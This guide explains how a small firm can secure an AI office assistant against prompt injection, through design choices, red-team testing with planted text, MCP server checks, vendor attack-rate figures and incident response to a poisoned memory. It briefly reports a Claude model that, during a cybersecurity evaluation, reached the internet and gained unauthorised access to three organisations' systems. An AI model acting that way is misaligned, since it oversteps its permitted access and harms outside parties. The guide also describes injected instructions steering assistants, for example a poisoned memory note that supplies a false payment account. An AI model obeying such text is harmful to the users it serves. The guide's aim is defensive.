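A firm that buys its assistant can't rewrite it around CaMeL, but it can ask for a point where it can apply its own rules. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how an agent exposes hooks, points at which it pauses for a decision, so that the same rules can work with different vendors' products. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

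In the draft of version 0.1.0, the agent reports each step to a separate program called a guardian. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the step, ask for approval, or defer the decision. Pillar Security, a vendor that took part in the work, says a simple product can implement only a small mandatory core.

The core of the draft Agent Control Standard (ACS) includes hooks for plugin calls and their results, but the hook for writing to memory is only recommended. Recording where data came from is a separate option, which the standard says is required for enforcement in the style of FIDES or CaMeL. A product could therefore conform to the standard without giving the guardian a way to tell Ruth's words from the roofer's. The IT manager should ask which hooks and options a product supports, even if the vendor calls it "ACS-compliant". He should also ask which ACS the vendor means, because Microsoft's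 separate *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials. That document is built around a portable file that Microsoft says defines when and how an agent's policies apply.

### Choosing for Ruth's assistant

The IT manager can use different designs for different tasks. The model can summarize outside mail in a session where it can only reply to Ruth. For requests with predictable steps, like the caretaker's email, it can follow a fixed plan with checks on the recipient. Anything that changes where money goes should stay with the accounts team.

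CaMeL or FIDES would make sense if the firm later wanted the assistant to send mail all day without supervision. For a few messages a week, it is simpler for the assistant to write drafts and Ruth to send them. She is also more likely to read a draft than an approval box that appears after dozens of others that day.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it gives up | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
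| A more resistant model alone | Nothing; attacks succeed less often | Nothing | The assistant has no private data and can't act |
| Two of the three properties | No data theft, if private data or every outward channel is really absent | Tasks that need all three in one session | You are starting out, or buying a product you can't modify |
| Human approval | Nothing beyond the reviewer's attention | Speed; the reviewer's time | Risky actions are rare and the reviewer can see what will happen |
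| Action-selector | Outside text can't steer the model | Any answer based on what the assistant fetches | A short menu covers the users' requests |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside text can't add or reorder calls | Tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads | The steps are predictable and a wrong message body is tolerable |
| Map-reduce | One document can't affect how the model reads another | Comparisons between documents | You are sorting or filtering many outside files |
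| Dual LLM | The model that holds the plugins never reads outside text | Simplicity; some flexible tasks | The assistant must handle outside text and also act |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording can't influence the final reply | Replies that depend on that wording | Strangers use the application directly |
| CaMeL or FIDES | Code blocks actions that break the rules, if labels and rules are right | Some tasks, more computing, and work on rules; CaMeL also needs a rewritten agent | The assistant acts often on private data and a breach would be costly |
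| No model | A steered model can't cause the action | The convenience | One wrong action would be intolerable |

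## Testing an application and responding to a breach

The IT manager has decided that the assistant will draft mail instead of sending it, follow fixed plans for predictable requests, and keep no payment details in memory. He doesn't yet know whether the installed assistant does this. The earlier checks each covered one part, while a full test follows an outsider's text from where it enters to the harm it could do. The firm should repeat that test whenever the model, a plugin or the standing instructions change.

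### The test procedure

1. Write down the forbidden outcome in terms that code can check. "Nobody manipulates the assistant" is too vague. "No text from the landlords' file reaches an outside server" is something a program can look for in a log.
2. Build a copy of the application with test accounts and invented landlords, tenants and bank details. Give each record its own invented word, as in the test of the shared drive.
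3. Put harmless marker text in every input on the map: an email, an invitation, a brochure on the drive, a web page, a plugin's description, a plugin's result, a pasted paragraph and a saved note. Each marker asks the assistant to mention a different colour, so the reply shows which one the model followed.
4. Run Ruth's ordinary requests with no markers. Count how many the assistant completes, and how often the forbidden outcome happens anyway.
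5. Run the same requests with the markers, many times each, because a model can answer identical input differently.
6. Show the testers the results and let them rewrite their texts to aim at the forbidden outcome. Fix the number of tries in advance and record it.
7. For every run, note whether the text reached the context window, whether the model attempted the forbidden call, whether the outcome happened, and whether Ruth got what she asked for.

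The fourth step matters because an assistant can leak data without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office work that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Astra produced a harmful outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of these tests, or 3.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Because the tasks were chosen to be hard, these rates don't predict what would happen in Ruth's office. But a tester who skipped the fourth step could blame an injection for a mistake the assistant makes without one.

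The results for Calder & Finch might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Condition | Runs | Model tried to send data out | Data left | Ruth's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Fixed texts | 100 | 2 | 0 | 91 |
| Testers adapting their texts | 100 | 17 | 0 | 78 |

No data leaked because the mail plugin has no send function, and receiving more emails won't change that. The model still followed the planted instructions in 17 runs, which the firm needs to know before it restores sending. The planted texts also did a smaller harm, shown in the last column, by stopping Ruth's work in some runs.

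The test copy also needs to be contained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model reached the internet during tests involving an outside company's evaluation environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Ruth's assistant is far less capable of breaking into systems, but a test copy with a working access token could still email a real landlord. The IT manager should not give the copy any access token that works on a live account, and should confirm from outside that the copy can reach only the firm's test domain.

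### Testing MCP servers without the assistant

PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the company behind the web-testing program Burp Suite, points out that an MCP server is a web service that accepts requests from any program that can send them. A tester who works only through the assistant sees only the requests its model writes, so the tester should also send requests to the server directly, if the firm runs it or has the owner's permission. PortSwigger names the faults in the first column, and the checks are based on those faults.

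| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The server hides a function but doesn't restrict it | Copy the function's name from an administrator's list and call it from an ordinary account |
| Weak protection of resources and prompts, which servers offer alongside functions | Ask for another account's file by its address |
| Revealing server information | Read everything the server sends before sign-in, looking for internal names and credentials |
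| Authentication that fails open, so that an error lets the request through | Send requests with no access token, an expired one and a damaged one |
| A session ID accepted as proof of identity | Send one test account's session ID from the other account |
| OAuth faults | Repeat the redirect, consent and audience checks for access tokens |

The session check matters mainly for servers that still follow a revision of MCP from before July 2026.

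### Two sessions and two users

The IT manager spreads the test over two days because detecting a planted memory takes more than one conversation. The manager also adds a second test account, for a colleague called Owen, because a leak between accounts can't be detected from only one.

On the first day, the assistant in Ruth's account summarises an email that contains a marker, then saves a short report to the shared drive. The tester ends the session and deletes the email. On the second day, he asks a related question from Ruth's account, then the same question from Owen's. If the marker appears in Ruth's answer, it survived in her assistant's memory or in the report. If it appears in Owen's, it crossed between users. The memory store may not be at fault, because Owen's retriever can find the report that Ruth's assistant wrote. The tester should record separately whether the marker was stored,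 whether it was recalled, and whether the assistant acted on it.

Testing shared memory requires more accounts. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, who runs the agent-memory company Vectorize, says that most products keep one user's memories out of another's sessions but few handle team memories or graded levels of access. If the firm gives the property team a shared memory, the tester should also ask for the team's stored information from an account outside the team and from one recently removed from the team.

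### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several results in earlier sections, works much like this procedure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as simulating an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread mail and forwarding the summary to a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. The attacker's text appears in realistic content, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether a message was sent or money moved, so no language model has to judge the result.

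AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a plain request from the user. If the agent can't do the job even then, its failure to do it under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack. Similarly, one model in the memory tests looked safe because it never sent any mail.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, but the 2026 description counts more than 900 combinations, so a vendor who quotes a score should say which version it used. The 2024 paper describes its own attacks as relatively simple. Because they are public, a builder can adjust a defence until those particular attacks fail, a flaw that *The Attacker Moves Second* exposed in earlier tests. Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum on them.

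A test may also deliver the attack text through only one surface, such as email. A firm that compares models this way is assuming that the comparison will hold on other surfaces. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested that assumption by running 13 models through AgentDojo's four settings on two attack surfaces.

AgentDojo measures normal work as well as attacks. *StepGuard* (2026), which puts a checking model in front of each plugin call, reports both the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed. It also uses AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark in which outside text sometimes contains instructions that help with the task. AgentDyn can therefore reveal when a defence ignores every outside instruction, including useful ones such as a contractor's "use the side gate on Mill Street", which Ruth wants in her calendar entry.

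### Rates in the vendors' system cards

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model before release. The September card for GPT-6 Astra gives results from two injection tests. The security firm Gray Swan ran one, using attacks selected from its own arena. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, for the other. The company trained GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

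Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The rates for Opus 5 come from its July system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Gray Swan figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result.

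| Model | Test, and who ran it | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks; Gray Swan, with OpenAI | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red; OpenAI | Average per attempt | Not given with the figure | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 1 | Not given with the figure | 0.2% |
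| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | Not given with the figure | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, reported by Anthropic | Not given with the figure | Not given with the figure | 0% |

Test setup affects these rates, so the gap between 8.5% and 2.0% does not show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 27.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in OpenAI's card, 20.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, and 3.77% in OpenAI's GPT-Red test. The model has the same name in all three, so much of the spread must come from how each company set up its test.

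The 0.21% figure also calls for some caution, because OpenAI both trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red. Gray Swan's attacks date from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them probably never practised on Astra. Neither number measures the chance of a breach at a customer's office.

Older cards show how much the missing details can matter. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8% success rate. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards around Opus 4.8 cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. A supplier that builds on the bare model may not have those safeguards, so a buyer should ask for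 the rate that matches the product.

The buyer should also ask which model reads the outside text, because suppliers often give routine work like summarising mail to a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. These results will date quickly. Anthropic has already released a newer model, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

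### What repeated attempts can and can't show

Ruth's assistant may read hundreds of outside messages a month, so a low rate per message can still add up to a likely breach. If every malicious message has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test proves. Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, they would still see 300 failures in a row with probability

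*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049*

or about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, then, 300 clean trials rule out rates above about 1% and nothing lower. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the limit is about 2.3%, and that holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If one of ten scenarios fails 10% of the time and the other nine never fail, the average rate is 1%. After 100 tries at each, an attacker has almost certainly broken only the weak one, or 10% of the scenarios, while the formula for independent attempts gives 63%. Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen shows the same kind of gap as Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives its rate by the 200th attempt as 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, whereas independent tries at 17.8% would almost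 certainly have succeeded by then.

Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If testers run ten texts 30 times each, they have 300 runs but perhaps not much more evidence than ten trials would give. Ten trials with no successful attack are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which breaks the assumption in the more dangerous direction. If his first attempt had a 1% chance of success and each failure raised the next attempt's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, he would have about a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Because he adapts, 300 clean trials with fixed texts put no upper limit on his chance of success.

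The firm should therefore ask for both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked within a stated number of tries. The two can differ widely, and the second matters more to an attacker who needs only one success. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment but reported the result as a percentage of attacks.

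### Logs to switch on before anything happens

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing stored transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Calder & Finch needs to store transcripts of its own from the day it starts using the assistant, because it could not carry out such a review without them.

| Log | What it lets the firm find out |
|---|---|
| The full context window of every model call, with the source of each passage and the model's version | Which text the model had read before it acted |
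| Every plugin call, with its inputs, its result, the account used and any approval | What the assistant did, and whether a person agreed |
| Every passage the retriever returned | Which document a false answer came from |
| Every memory entry written, changed, recalled or deleted, with its source | When a false note arrived and which sessions used it |
| Outgoing web requests and DNS lookups, with full addresses | Whether data left, and to whom |
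| Access tokens issued, refreshed and revoked | Which accounts an attacker could have reached |
| Changes to instructions, function descriptions and packages | Whether the application itself had changed |

A firm has to keep its logs for longer than the application keeps its memories. Calder & Finch keeps some of Ruth's preferences for a year, so if it deletes logged context windows after 30 days, nobody will be able to trace an old note to the email it came from. The supplier's servers send some requests that never appear in the firm's own records, so the contract should specify which logs the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over.

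A log of every context window creates its own risk because it will collect API keys, credentials and sensitive documents, like those Latimer found in the long-term memory of the coding agents he used. The firm should remove credentials before writing the log, store it where the assistant can't read it, and let very few people open it.

### Responding to a poisoned memory

Suppose one note survived from before the IT manager wrote his memory rules. Ruth asks where to send the roofer's payment, and the assistant gives an account number that doesn't match the firm's supplier record. She calls the IT manager before paying. He takes the following steps in order, because each step protects the ones after it.

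1. Stop outgoing actions. He turns off the web plugin, images and links in replies, scheduled tasks, and any function that sends or shares. He turns off memory writing too. The accounts team holds all payments to the roofer. Nobody asks the assistant to explain or correct the note, since that conversation could overwrite it.
2. Revoke access tokens. He cancels the assistant's access tokens and refresh tokens at the mail, calendar and drive services, rather than just changing Ruth's password. This may seem excessive for one wrong account number, but he doesn't yet know whether the same attacker also took data. He leaves the plugins installed, in case removing them erases their records.
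3. Preserve the logs and the memory. He copies the notes, summaries, search index and logs to storage the assistant can't reach, and suspends automatic deletion. The supplier has to do the same. A 30-day expiry rule could otherwise destroy the evidence that night.
4. Trace the source text. The memory log shows which session wrote the note, and that session's context window contains the roofer's email. Latimer's advice is to establish whether a poisoned entry came from an MCP server, a plugin's response or an insider, because the answer determines what to contain. If the note has no recorded source, the IT manager searches the stored context windows for the earliest one with the false number. Then he works forwards: which sessions recalled the note, what the assistant did in them, and who else received the email.
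5. Remove the source and everything derived from it. He starts with the email, in every mailbox that received it, so that the assistant can't save the note again. Then he deletes the note, any summary that repeats it, reports saved to the drive, their passages in the index, cached answers and calendar entries. He records each deletion so that he can repeat it if the firm ever restores a backup. The preserved copy stays in its separate storage as evidence.
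6. Notify those affected. Ruth and the accounts team need the false number so they can check past payments. If money has gone to it, the bank needs to know at once, whatever step the IT manager has reached. If the logs show that landlords' bank details left the firm, the landlords need to know which details and when. UK and EU law generally gives a firm 72 hours from learning of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so he may have to report before he has finished tracing.
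7. Retest. In the test copy, he sends the original email to the old configuration to confirm that it reproduces the fault, then to the repaired one. He asks about the payment in a later session and from Owen's account, lets a tester rewrite the email, and checks that Ruth's ordinary requests still work. Only then does he issue new access tokens, starting with the plugins that can only read.
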